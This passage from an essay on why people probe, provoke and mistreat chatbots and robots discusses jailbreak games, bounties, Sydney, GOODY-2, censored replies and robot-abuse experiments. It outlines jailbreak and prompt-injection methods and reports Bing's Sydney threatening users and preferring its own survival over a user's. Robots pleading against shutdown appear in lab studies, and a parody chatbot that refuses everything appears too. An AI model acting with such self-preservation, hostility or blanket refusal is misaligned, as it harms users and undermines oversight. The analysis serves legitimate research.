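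Like the Luda chats, these posts include only what people chose to share. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng also replaced posts marked "not safe for work", which probably removed some attempts to get sexual or violent content. The sample ends on 9 January 2023, when OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions. They chose that date partly because they expected the new rules to limit play.

The survey by Grosse and Ebert, described in the first section, included people who may never have posted about a chatbot. The 906 regular users it covered came from a sample of 3,270 British adults that was representative in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 231 who had tried to get round a refusal, 114 had tried once and 117 several times.

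Of all 906 users, 14.2% had done it to explore the chatbot's limits, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get particular information. Each motive applied to a little over half of the 231 who had done it, because 103 of them gave two or all three.

Women made up 42% of the regular users but only 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert put age, gender, experience and similar traits into one statistical model, none of them predicted who would try.

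### Three games built on refusal

The following games include refusals that their designers want players to overcome, unlike those in ordinary chatbots, which are meant to stop people. Each game makes this challenge worth playing in a different way.

Hacc-Man (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) is a jailbreaking game played on a 1980s-style arcade cabinet with a joystick, a keyboard and a button marked "Hacc". It has six "opponents", each a chatbot with a job and something it must not do. The player might have to make a children's storyteller swear, get a free car from a dealership's chatbot or persuade a city council's chatbot to reveal the mayor's home address. Each challenge has a list of valid solutions, and the player wins when the chatbot's reply contains one of them.

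When a chatbot in Hacc-Man refuses a request, the player can try again as often as they like. A stuck player can press a Help button to see the chatbot's instructions, which users of real products don't normally get to see. Some opponents are harder than others, but players don't have to move up from one to the next, and they have nothing to lose. Valentim and colleagues wanted to raise awareness of how fragile these systems are, collect data on creative problem-solving and make people more confident with language models. They suggest that the player's role matters, because someone who normally asks a chatbot for help becomes an intruder or a master.

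Gandalf, a game from the Swiss security company Lakera, has a much larger audience. The player must get a language model to reveal a password and then type that password into a separate box, which makes success unambiguous. As Lakera explained shortly after the launch in 2023, the first of the seven original levels has no defences. The second adds an instruction to the model to keep the password secret, and later levels add filters that check the player's message, the model's reply or both. The seventh combines several of these.

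The refusals are written as jokes, but they also give players clues. When a filter finds the password in the model's reply, the player sees a message that begins "I was about to reveal the password". The player can infer that the model had already produced the password and only the last check blocked it. When a second language model detects a leak, the message may be "I see you're trying to avoid detection, but I won't fall for this trickery". A player who pays attention to these messages can work out which defence to attack next. An ordinary "I can't help with that" provides much less information.

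Lakera's levels did not get steadily harder. The company found the fourth to be one of the most difficult, and players beat the sixth more easily than it had expected. At first only 8% of players got past level seven. Lakera later found that almost 17% had reached the final level. By then it had published an explanation of the defences, with examples of prompts that beat them, which may have helped players.

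In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report that more than a million people had played the game, sending over 40 million prompts and password guesses. They also ran a new version of the game as an experiment in October and November 2024, randomly assigning players to different models and tasks and varying the order of the middle levels. The last level combined all the earlier defences. Everyone who attempted it had beaten every previous level, but only 3 to 6% succeeded, depending on the task.

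The third game, Freysa, charged players for each message they sent to an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and that the price rose by 0.78% with every message, up to $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of the fees. In November 2024, after 482 attempts by 195 players, someone tricked the agent into approving a transfer and won $47,316.05.

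Refusals in Freysa were theatrical. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* quotes one in which the AI called the player's proposal imaginative, then said it "collides with the impenetrable wall of my core directive". After each refusal, the failed player's money went into the pot and the next attempt became more expensive.

Freysa may be an exception to the previous section's argument that making each try more expensive should discourage people, because the prize grew along with the fee. At 0.78% a message, the fee doubles about every 89 messages. If the prize pool contained only its share of the fees, a player who cared only about money would have needed roughly a 15% chance of winning to break even after 10 messages, but only 2% after 100 and 1% after 482. The reported figures fit this pattern. The final message cost $449.22 and the prize was about $47,300,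 so sending it was worthwhile for such a player who thought it had at least a 1-in-105 chance of winning.

Players could also earn money from failed attempts. If time ran out with no winner, the last person to send a message would generally get a larger share of the pool, and the other players would split the rest. That gave people a reason to send one more message even if they had no hope of persuading Freysa.

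Freysa's developers lowered the fee cap to $20 for the second contest because, according to the agent's reply to The Block, many people "were scared to message". That contest paid out about $12,900. The objective changed in the third contest, which gave players five messages to get Freysa to say "I love you". The winner collected about $20,800.

### Whether the play is harmful

One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into "a new passion". The complaint has some force because sharing jailbreaks builds a community but also spreads them to people with other motives. According to Metz, a visitor to Jailbreak Chat sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a petrol bomb. Whoever wrote it may only have wanted to beat the model, but someone who wanted to make the bomb could use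 the same prompt.

Another participant thought the harm depends mainly on who sees the output. If a private chatbot is rude to the person who provoked it, "who cares, right?" But they also described a website that generated illustrated stories for children and displayed pictures of beheadings after people attacked it.

The usual defence is that players find flaws which developers can then fix. The interviews partly support this. A professional red teamer, whose job is to attack systems so that their owners can improve them, said the team had started by doing what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2023 that "democratized red teaming", or testing by the public, was one reason the company released its models.

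Games can also produce useful evidence. Pfister and colleagues took attacks that had slipped past every defence in their experiment and calculated that locking players out after three flagged attempts would have stopped 75% of them, because most of the players responsible had already failed several times. A lockout is a practical way to limit repeated attempts, but it would also block more innocent users whose requests look suspicious. The researchers caution that extracting a password is a narrow task, so results from Gandalf may not apply to other systems.

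This defence works only if the developer learns of the flaw and can repair it. A screenshot on a public forum may reach the developer, but it reaches everyone else at the same time, and until the flaw is fixed it mainly helps people who want to misuse the model. Private reporting avoids this problem but doesn't provide the audience that some players want.

The Block also mentions a worry that games like Freysa encourage people to exploit AI systems. The only reply it reports is from Freysa, through the developers who run the contests, so it is weak evidence. None of the studies of these games followed players afterwards to see how they treated other chatbots.

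### Bounties and official contests

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws in a product. OpenAI and Anthropic both have bounties that cover jailbreaks, which in principle give players a challenge, a prize and a safe place to send what they find. Anthropic says its programme is partly meant to encourage people to report already public jailbreaks through "one central legitimate channel".

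Anthropic has also run contests that resemble the games. Anthropic reported that in the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 it opened a public challenge with eight levels on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a single "universal" jailbreak, a method that works whatever the question. Anthropic says the first version of these defences had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so it had good reason to look for the jailbreaks that still worked.

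People can put a great deal of effort into contests. The table also includes Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect their own accounts and try to talk their way into other people's. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024.

| Contest | Players | Attempts | Average per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first contest | 195 | 482 | 2.5 |
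| Gandalf, 2024 experiment | 15,448 | 279,675 | 18 |
| Tensor Trust | 3,244 | 415,644 | 128 |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | over 300,000 | about 885 |

The organisers counted attempts in different ways, and a few very persistent people may account for much of each total. Still, the only one of these contests known to have charged for each attempt had the lowest average. In Tensor Trust, only 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded, but people kept attacking. The previous section linked this kind of occasional reward to persistence, although players had plenty of other reasons to continue.

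It is much less clear that this effort would otherwise have gone into attacking live products. No study appears to have measured whether people who join a bounty or play Gandalf then make fewer attempts on ordinary chatbots. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Lakera's David Haber, who told The Stack that when Anthropic publishes a new type of attack, people try it on Gandalf within minutes. That shows the game attracts people with new attacks to try, but they could be trying them on ChatGPT as well.

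The terms of the bounties also exclude most casual players. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Its biology programme pays more but admits fewer people. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the programme's reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent but private (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must describe their experience and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. These terms may suit a specialist who wants money or a professional reputation, but they offer little to someone who wants to post a screenshot of a chatbot swearing.

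Free games come closer to what those people want, and are still available. Lakera has released a sequel to Gandalf, Agent Breaker, which GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf* describes as a set of ten AI applications to break. *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) recounts an ITWeb Brainstorm journalist's attempts at the original in May 2026. But these games offer only the contest, and roughly half of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get past a refusal were at least partly after particular information, which beating Gandalf would not give them.

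Games might also increase jailbreak attempts on live products by teaching people who had never thought of jailbreaking that they can do it. Hacc-Man's designers hope players will come away more confident, and a player who has just persuaded a fictional dealership to hand over a car may want to try the same on a real one.

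## When the refusal itself is the entertainment

People who play Gandalf or Freysa put up with refusals in order to win something. Other users enjoy the refusal itself, or the protest that comes with it, and would lose interest if the chatbot did as they asked. Most of what is known about these users comes from developers, journalists and forum posts, which give a fair idea of what people enjoyed but are a poor guide to how many enjoyed it.

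### Mitsuku's comebacks

Steve Worswick created Mitsuku, a chatbot now called Kuki that people talk to for company or amusement. His first bot was a teddy bear on his music website. Dimitropoulos reports in *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* that Worswick noticed more visitors came to talk to the bear than to listen to the music, and that much of the attention was sexual. Mitsuku had the same problem, with abuse, swearing and sex talk in around 30% of users' messages.

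Worswick didn't think software could suffer. But he didn't want to provide "a punching bag for abusive users", and chat logs full of swear words were no help in improving the bot. He tried three approaches in turn:

1. **Patience.** Mitsuku stayed calm when users insulted it. Worswick says this encouraged more bullying, because users felt they had found "a weak victim to pick on".
2. **Bans.** Abusive users got five warnings, each with a siren, and then a ban of a few days. The bans worked, but visits to the site fell and so did its advertising revenue.
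3. **Comebacks.** Mitsuku insulted users back. In one exchange a user calls it ugly, and it replies that the user's face "would make an onion cry". The user swears in surprise, Mitsuku calls that impolite, and the user decides that the bot is "pretty cool".

Worswick says abusers became friendlier once Mitsuku returned their abuse. People also shared its replies on internet forums because few bots talked back to abusers.

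This is one developer's account of his own product. He gives no figures for abuse before and after each change, and other things may have changed in the meantime. The user in the example may have become friendlier because they gained some respect for Mitsuku, or because they wanted a funny reaction and got one.

Either way, anyone who reads that exchange on a forum learns that insulting Mitsuku gets a good reply. So comebacks could calm individual users and still increase total abuse. If they halved the insults each provoker sent but tripled the number of provokers, the total would rise by half.

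Comebacks also made financial sense for Worswick's site. *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation*, published by ICONIQ, which now owns the bot, describes it as "engagement-oriented by design" and advertises an average of 64 conversational turns per session. By that measure, keeping a user trading insults is better than banning them. A later section describes experiments comparing counter-attacks with other replies.

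Mitsuku's replies are mostly written by hand. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys also wrote an earlier bot's hostility by hand. He took the idea of ELIZA, a program that imitated a sympathetic therapist, and added aggression, profanity and an unpredictable mood because he thought that would be interesting. Modern language models can produce a hostile character that nobody planned.

### Sydney's objections

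On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users discovered that its internal code name was Sydney and that it could become argumentative, gloomy or threatening. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posted its confidential rules on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot about himself, it called him a potential threat.

Von Hagen's tweet about this reply got more than 4,000 likes, according to Know Your Meme. A Reddit user got over 600 upvotes in a day for a post about "accidentally" making Bing seem depressed by telling it that it couldn't remember conversations. In TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business*, von Hagen said he had used the chatbot "a lot every day" since it wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

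The technology analyst Ben Thompson spent about two hours talking with Sydney and described the conversation in his newsletter, Stratechery, that month. He asked how it would take revenge on von Hagen if it had no rules. It declined politely, so he told it to pretend the rules didn't apply. It then wrote several paragraphs about revenge, but a line about not knowing how to discuss the topic replaced them before he could take a screenshot.

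Thompson sent six more messages in that chat. He asked for the erased answer, said he was a researcher, argued that hypothetical scenarios matter, and invented a rule forbidding Sydney to disagree with him. Finally he asked why it was such a bad assistant, and it asked why he was such a bad researcher. He had more success in a new chat, where he sympathised with Sydney and asked how an AI that was its exact opposite would behave.

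Thompson compared all this to *Hades*, a video game in which players start again whenever they die but keep some of what they have collected. He was disappointed every time Bing ran a web search, because he wasn't interested in facts. In his last conversation he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise. Sydney replied that he was not a good person and that it would end the conversation, block him and report him to its developers. He called this "an incredible experience".

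Thompson, then, was drawn to a personality with feelings to hurt and secrets to give away. One of the best moments of his day was a reply that a user would normally take as a signal to stop. Microsoft had not fully expected this kind of use. *The new Bing & Edge*, its blog post about the first week, noted that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment". It added that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended, partly because the model tended to reflect the tone of the questions.

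Later models may do the same. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a study in which researchers had ChatGPT 4.0 take part in five real arguments over parking, taken from films. As the humans escalated, ChatGPT could escalate too. If that happens in ordinary use, a rude and persistent user can create the hostile character they wanted.

It is less clear how much of Bing's popularity came from Sydney's outbursts. TheWrap called the screenshots "great marketing" and reported that downloads of the Bing app had risen from a little over 10,000 a day to more than 267,000 on one Saturday. But that Saturday, 11 February, was before von Hagen's tweet and the post about Bing's depression, and Microsoft was also encouraging people to download the app to move up the waiting list.

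Long Bing Chat sessions were uncommon. Microsoft told Ars Technica that 90% of chats had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more (*Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy*). Some users in the long chats were presumably just asking a lot of questions.

Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day, and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself or its feelings. Ars Technica found anger and grief on Reddit's Bing forum, including complaints about the stock reply that now ended conversations. Some of these users had felt sorry for Sydney and wanted people to treat it kindly, so not everyone who missed it had enjoyed upsetting it. The 1,661 supporters listed on a petition called *#FreeSydney* asked Microsoft to preserve a version of it for the sake of internet history.

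The new limits made Sydney duller and harder to provoke, which probably put off most people who came for the drama. But a few people saw the limits as a new challenge. Cristiano Giardina, for example, built a website called Bring Sydney Back, which used hidden text to override Bing's instructions and revive the persona.

### A chatbot that refuses everything

GOODY-2 is a parody of a cautious AI model, released in early 2024 by Brian Moore and Mike Lacher of the Los Angeles art studio BRAIN. It refuses every request and explains why. On its website, GOODY-2 declines to add two and two because the answer would implicitly support a "human-centric" system of numbers. In KUNC's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2* (2024), a radio presenter asks whether the moon is made of cheese. GOODY-2 replies that discussing the idea could mislead people who took it literally and so undermine scientific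 understanding, and the presenter responds, "Buzzkill."

People use GOODY-2 because it is funny, and they help to create the humour by thinking of questions so innocent that any objection must be absurd. Each question gets a new objection, which gives them a reason to ask another. If GOODY-2 had answered "I can't help with that" every time, the joke would have worn off after two or three questions.

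Lacher reports that GOODY-2 answered over half a million messages in its first two weeks, or about 36,000 a day. He doesn't say how many people sent them or how many came back. Some users probably tried to trick it into giving a straight answer, but it refuses even to add two and two, so it had nothing useful to reveal. Most people presumably kept sending messages because they enjoyed the refusals.

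Hackaday's *Meet GOODY-2, the World's Most Responsible and Least Helpful AI* (2024) points out that real AI models can seem "overly priggish" when they refuse reasonable requests, a trait the parody exaggerates. A real assistant that lectures someone about a harmless question can be funny for the same reason, but its developer doesn't want users to go looking for more examples.

### Missing names and vanishing answers

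Unlike GOODY-2, which gives too many reasons for its refusals, ChatGPT attracted a crowd in late 2024 by giving none. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* traces the first questions about the name "David Mayer" to a Reddit post of 26 November. Whenever the name came up, ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat. USA Today reported that this "mysterious reply" prompted a flurry of further attempts on Reddit, none of which worked.

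404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes one ingenious attempt, in which a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left and got the same error. The players already knew the name. They wanted to find a way round the block or learn why it existed.

Five threads on Reddit's conspiracy forum discussed the name. Many posters suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that features in many antisemitic conspiracy theories. Ars Technica found no evidence for this. Users then discovered that other names caused the same error, including those of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and an Australian mayor, Brian Hood.

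OpenAI seems to have blocked the names because, as Willison noted, many of the people concerned had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The block affected only the consumer apps, and developers using the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still produce the names. OpenAI called the David Mayer problem a glitch and fixed it within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused an error and that the company wouldn't say why.

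That silence gave people more to discuss. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?*, one commenter called it an example of the "redactor's dilemma". OpenAI had admitted that it had a tool for hiding names but declined to say whether a privacy request was involved, and the commenter took this as confirmation that one was. The commenter was guessing at OpenAI's reasons, but the comment shows how people can treat a refusal to explain as a clue.

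Users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could see text that the app was withholding. Fortune (2025) reported in January that when someone asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the app began to display an answer, then deleted it and suggested talking about something else. Many people on social media had seen the same thing. Futurism describes a screen recording, shared on Reddit, in which an answer about the "Tank Man" photograph disappears.

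Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested the app for the German broadcaster DW. In English, DeepSeek wrote hundreds of words on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the status of Taiwan, then deleted them about two seconds later. In Chinese, it mostly refused political questions immediately or repeated official slogans. Li found that replacing "Xi Jinping" with "China" sometimes produced a reply, and advised English-language users to save their answers quickly.

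When a chatbot starts to answer and the text is then deleted, the likely cause is a filter that checks the text after the model has started to produce it. To a user, it looks like a censor is stopping a chatbot that wants to talk. A recording of the deletion is dramatic and also serves as evidence of censorship, so people who shared one may have had a political purpose as well as an interest in the spectacle.

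### Do mysterious refusals attract more attempts?

A refusal may attract more probing if it comes without an explanation or appears halfway through an answer. An unexplained refusal leaves the user with a puzzle. A deleted answer, like some of Gandalf's messages, shows that the model can produce the content, which makes another attempt look worthwhile. Sometimes the attempt succeeds. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes a retracted reply that appeared in full when the reporters sent the same prompt in a new chat.

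The cases themselves fit the claim only partly.

| Chatbot | Main attraction | Reason given for refusing or objecting | Could users get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | Comebacks | The user's rudeness | There was nothing to get past |
| Sydney | Personality | Its rules, or the user's behaviour | Sometimes, with a new approach |
| GOODY-2 | Humour | Always, at length | No |
| ChatGPT ("David Mayer") | Mystery | None | Not until OpenAI fixed it |
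| DeepSeek | Visible deletion | Only that the topic was out of scope | Often, by reading fast or trying again |

GOODY-2 explains every refusal and still drew half a million messages. Sydney usually gave reasons too. Thompson sent six messages after the answer he received disappeared, which is the most direct example of someone trying to get a retracted reply back. But he had already persisted after a polite, fully explained refusal in the same chat, so he might have sent as many if nothing had disappeared.

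The history of ChatGPT's blocked names also fits the claim poorly. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reproduces a comment in which Benj Edwards of Ars Technica dates the filter to April 2023, after a dispute with Brian Hood. If he is right, at least one name may have caused unexplained errors for a year and a half before it drew crowds, which came after somebody posted about a name with no obvious owner or reason to be blocked.

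AI systems often refuse without giving a reason, and most of these refusals presumably attract no attention. Users can easily guess why a request for a bomb recipe gets "I can't help with that", but not why an ordinary name produces an error message. So whether a refusal attracts attention may depend less on whether it states a reason than on whether the user can think of one.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it is biased toward refusals that drew crowds, because journalists don't report on puzzling error messages that people ignored. A few hundred people may also have done most of the probing while thousands more only read about it, and upvotes and news stories don't distinguish between the two groups.

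An experiment could test the claim fairly easily. Researchers would give people a chatbot that withholds harmless information, and randomly assign them to get a plain refusal, an explained refusal, an unexplained error or an answer that disappears after two seconds. They would then count how many more times each person tried. They would also need to vary how easily people could guess why the information was withheld, and to record who read the disappearing answer, since those people would have less need to try again.

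Developers can avoid the DeepSeek problem without waiting for the result. If an app runs its filter before displaying any text, users never see an answer disappear. But everyone then waits longer for the first words of a reply, including the great majority whose questions the filter passes.

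## Whether showing distress or anger stops mistreatment

The users in the previous section enjoyed making a chatbot object. An objection might make other users feel guilty or uneasy enough to stop. Most experiments have used robots, and their results conflict. Some adults in laboratories held back when a robot pleaded with them. Children in a Japanese shopping centre attacked a robot even though about half of those interviewed thought it could feel what they were doing.

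### How much abuse chatbots receive

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) cites earlier research that found between 5% and 30% of users' messages to be abusive. Worswick's figure of around 30% for Mitsuku is at the top of that range, but it also includes swearing and sex talk.

Cercas Curry and colleagues also collected their own set of messages to three systems. Eight gender studies students rated the messages on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive, with at least three students rating each message.

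| System | What it does | Dates of the conversations | Share of ratings that were abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarbonBot | Tries to sell carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger | October 2019 to December 2020 | 6.7% |
| ELIZA | Imitates a therapist on a research institute's website | December 2002 to November 2007 | 21.2% |
| Alana v2 | Makes conversation through Amazon's Alexa | April 2017 to November 2018 | 27.2% |

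Only the CarbonBot figure usefully estimates how common abuse is, because the students rated every message in that dataset. For the other two systems, the researchers included extra conversations containing words from lists of profanities and hate speech, which raised the percentages. Even the CarbonBot figure may not apply to other systems, because people have little reason to chat with a bot that sells carbon offsets, and it warns them that it is recording the conversation.

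Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse, sexism 19% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%. Racism, homophobia and other types were each below 5%. The target was the system itself in 92% of cases, whereas less than half of the abusive posts in one large Twitter dataset addressed the other person in the conversation.

Alana, which has a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexism than the other two. ELIZA also has a female-sounding name but, like CarbonBot, got more insults about its intelligence. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore suggest that a name alone may not trigger strong stereotypes. But the systems also differ in many other ways, including who used them and in which decade.

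The students often disagreed about what counted as abuse. A message such as "wtf" could be an attack, or it could express surprise or frustration, like the "dumbass" from the student who learned that ChatGPT couldn't see images. The difference matters for discouraging abuse because a display of hurt feelings may affect someone harassing a chatbot differently from someone annoyed by a wrong answer.

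Showing distress or anger also makes a system seem more human, which could invite more abuse. In 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when the bot's behaviour appeared more humanlike. But the researchers did not vary Cleverbot's behaviour, so they couldn't tell what caused the aggression. The aggression may have come first, with insults drawing livelier and more human-sounding replies. Or people who become absorbed in a conversation may both get better replies and lose their temper more easily.

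### Adults who hold back when a robot objects

The clearest evidence that an objection can restrain people comes from a German study, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). In it, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and polite but businesslike with the others.

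An experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, chosen at random, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left it on. Of the 42 whose robot stayed silent, only one left it on. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to the decision.

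Even the participants who switched the robot off took longer when it had objected, 10.0 seconds on average against 4.7. Those who had dealt with the businesslike robot and then heard it plead took longest, at 14.4 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues think these people needed time to make sense of an emotional outburst from a robot that had shown no emotion before. But the times in this group varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. The objection did not noticeably slow participants who had strongly negative attitudes toward robots.

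The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so. Eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and two said they were curious whether it would go on interacting with them.

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave a robot more opportunities to object in an experiment published in 2014. Participants had to tell a Nao robot to knock down at least one of three towers of aluminium cans, and the experimenters said that more would be better. Shortly beforehand, the robot had finished building the red tower and said it was proud of it. If a participant told it to knock that tower down, the robot replied that it had only just built it. At the second command it pleaded that it had worked really hard. At the third it said "Please, no", knelt and sobbed, and at the fourth it obeyed. According to *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell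 and Scheutz, about half of the participants left the red tower standing, compared with none when the robot didn't protest.

A robot can also protest on another robot's behalf. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had one robot build the tower and a second receive the order to destroy it. Twenty of the 27 participants went ahead with the order despite the protest. Whether the second robot was a humanoid or a customised wheeled robot made no significant difference. According to Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, the effect of a protest also doesn't depend on whether the robot is defending its own work or another robot's.

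The people who spared the tower in that experiment didn't rate the robot as any more like a person than the others did. But when asked whether the robot was "supposed to" knock the red tower down, on a scale from 1 (no) to 9 (yes), they averaged 3.9, while those who destroyed the tower averaged 7.7. So the protest may have worked partly by changing what people thought the task required. However, participants answered after making their decision, and some may have been justifying it.

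Feeling sorry for a robot doesn't always change what people do to it. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urges participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's version, the learner was an actor who received no shocks, and 40% of participants went up to the maximum voltage. When other researchers used a robot as the learner, every participant went up to the maximum, even though they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

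### Children who carry on

Researchers in Osaka saw much less restraint when they sent Robovie II, a wheeled robot with humanlike behaviour, around a shopping centre. If someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside and went the other way if they didn't. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children, especially in unsupervised groups, deliberately blocked it. Some then hit and kicked it, and one called it an idiot eight times.

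Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues obtained usable interviews from 23 children, aged 5 to 9, who had seriously abused the robot. When asked why, 35% mentioned enjoyment, 22% curiosity and 17% following others, according to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*. Nearly three-quarters described the robot as humanlike, and only 13% thought it was like a machine. About half believed their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it.

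Believing that the robot could suffer did not make these children stop, and many of them enjoyed its reaction. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the sample would have left out any children whom the same belief had deterred. Some of the 23 may also not have thought about the robot's feelings until an adult asked.

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, examined how the abuse builds up. They first studied nine children who had committed serious abuse, following each from the first encounter with the robot until the child left. From these cases they developed a model with four stages:

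1. The child approaches the robot.
2. The child abuses it mildly.
3. The child abuses it physically.
4. The physical abuse becomes severe.

They then looked for events associated with moving from one stage to the next. In 12 hours of data covering 522 children who visited the area, a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were there. Children were also more likely to begin mild or physical abuse if another child was doing the same kind. A second dataset, covering 40 hours, included 363 children who physically abused the robot, or about nine an hour. Those children were more likely to move on to severe abuse if another child joined in or others encouraged them.

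These are correlations. Children who arrive together are often friends with similar ideas of fun, so two of them might kick a robot even if neither influenced the other. Still, the order of events fits the explanation some of the children gave, and it suggests that a robot is more likely to prevent abuse if it deals with the first child before the others join in.

### Running away and getting angry

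Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) had the Osaka robot leave before the abuse began. They had found that children mostly abused it in groups with no adults nearby. Their program estimated the risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around and whether the people present were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, the robot headed for a more crowded area or a taller person, who was probably an adult and might intervene.

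This reduced abuse in the real shopping centre, but Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to abandon its task each time. They add that polite, strong or emotional words had not worked well in the earlier research. Their study tested whether anger would let the robot stay and finish the job.

They began by asking ten members of their laboratory how they would behave if they were the abused robot and angry. From the answers they designed three kinds of anger:

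- **Furious anger.** The robot spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch, swung its arm and rotated from side to side. It might shout "Get out of the way, now!"
- **Quiet anger.** It looked down, lowered the pitch of its voice and warned that it was really getting angry.
- **Scolding anger.** It pointed at the child and lectured them on how unpleasant bullying is for the victim, in slightly difficult adult language.

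The robot's anger level ranged from 0 to 100. It rose by 2 per second while a child blocked the robot and fell by 0.5 per second while nobody did. Below 65 the robot made calm requests, from 65 it showed mild anger, and from 95 strong anger. A child who blocked a robot at level 0 would therefore see mild anger after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5. Once the level had reached 100, the robot needed more than 70 undisturbed seconds to become calm again, so a child who came back within a minute got an angry response straight away.

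Twenty-three Japanese children aged 7 to 9 each spent six minutes with the robot in four conditions, one for each kind of anger and one in which it only made calm requests. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a different robot. A student working with the researchers demonstrated how to block it and invited the child to try. After the child had seen the robot's reactions, the student moved to a corner, and the researchers counted how often the child blocked the robot from then on.

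Children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, or 37% less often. Quiet and scolding anger made no statistically significant difference compared with calm requests. The differences among the three kinds of anger weren't significant either, so we can't conclude that fury works better than the other two.

Fury also had no significant effect on the total time children spent in the robot's way. Standing in front of it for two minutes without a break counted as blocking it once, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean the robot could get more work done. Some children blocked it for very long periods however it behaved, including one who lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. These extreme cases may have hidden an effect on the other children.

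In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 23 children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or found it amusing. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say". Four felt sorry for the robot, and one of them said curiosity came first. So the same display can frighten a child and give them a reason to return. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that fury worked because it was scary, but they didn't measure fear directly. Nine children called the furious robot scary, only slightly more than the seven who called the scolding one scary.

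The set-up was also artificial. An adult had told the children that they could block the robot, whereas a child in a shopping centre might expect to get in trouble for it. Two of the children said the robot didn't really seem to be on patrol, so they may not have thought they were interrupting anything important. Nishiwaki and colleagues recommend trying other methods first, because a robot that shouts could scare children unnecessarily.

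### Why a protest restrains some people and attracts others

The results may conflict partly because the researchers studied different kinds of people. Horstmann and colleagues' participants had not set out to mistreat anything. They were considering an experimenter's suggestion to switch the robot off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had already blocked, hit or kicked a robot that asked them to move. A protest might deter most people who have no strong wish to continue, but none of those who do. Both sets of results would then be correct, but neither would show how a protest affects the total amount of mistreatment.

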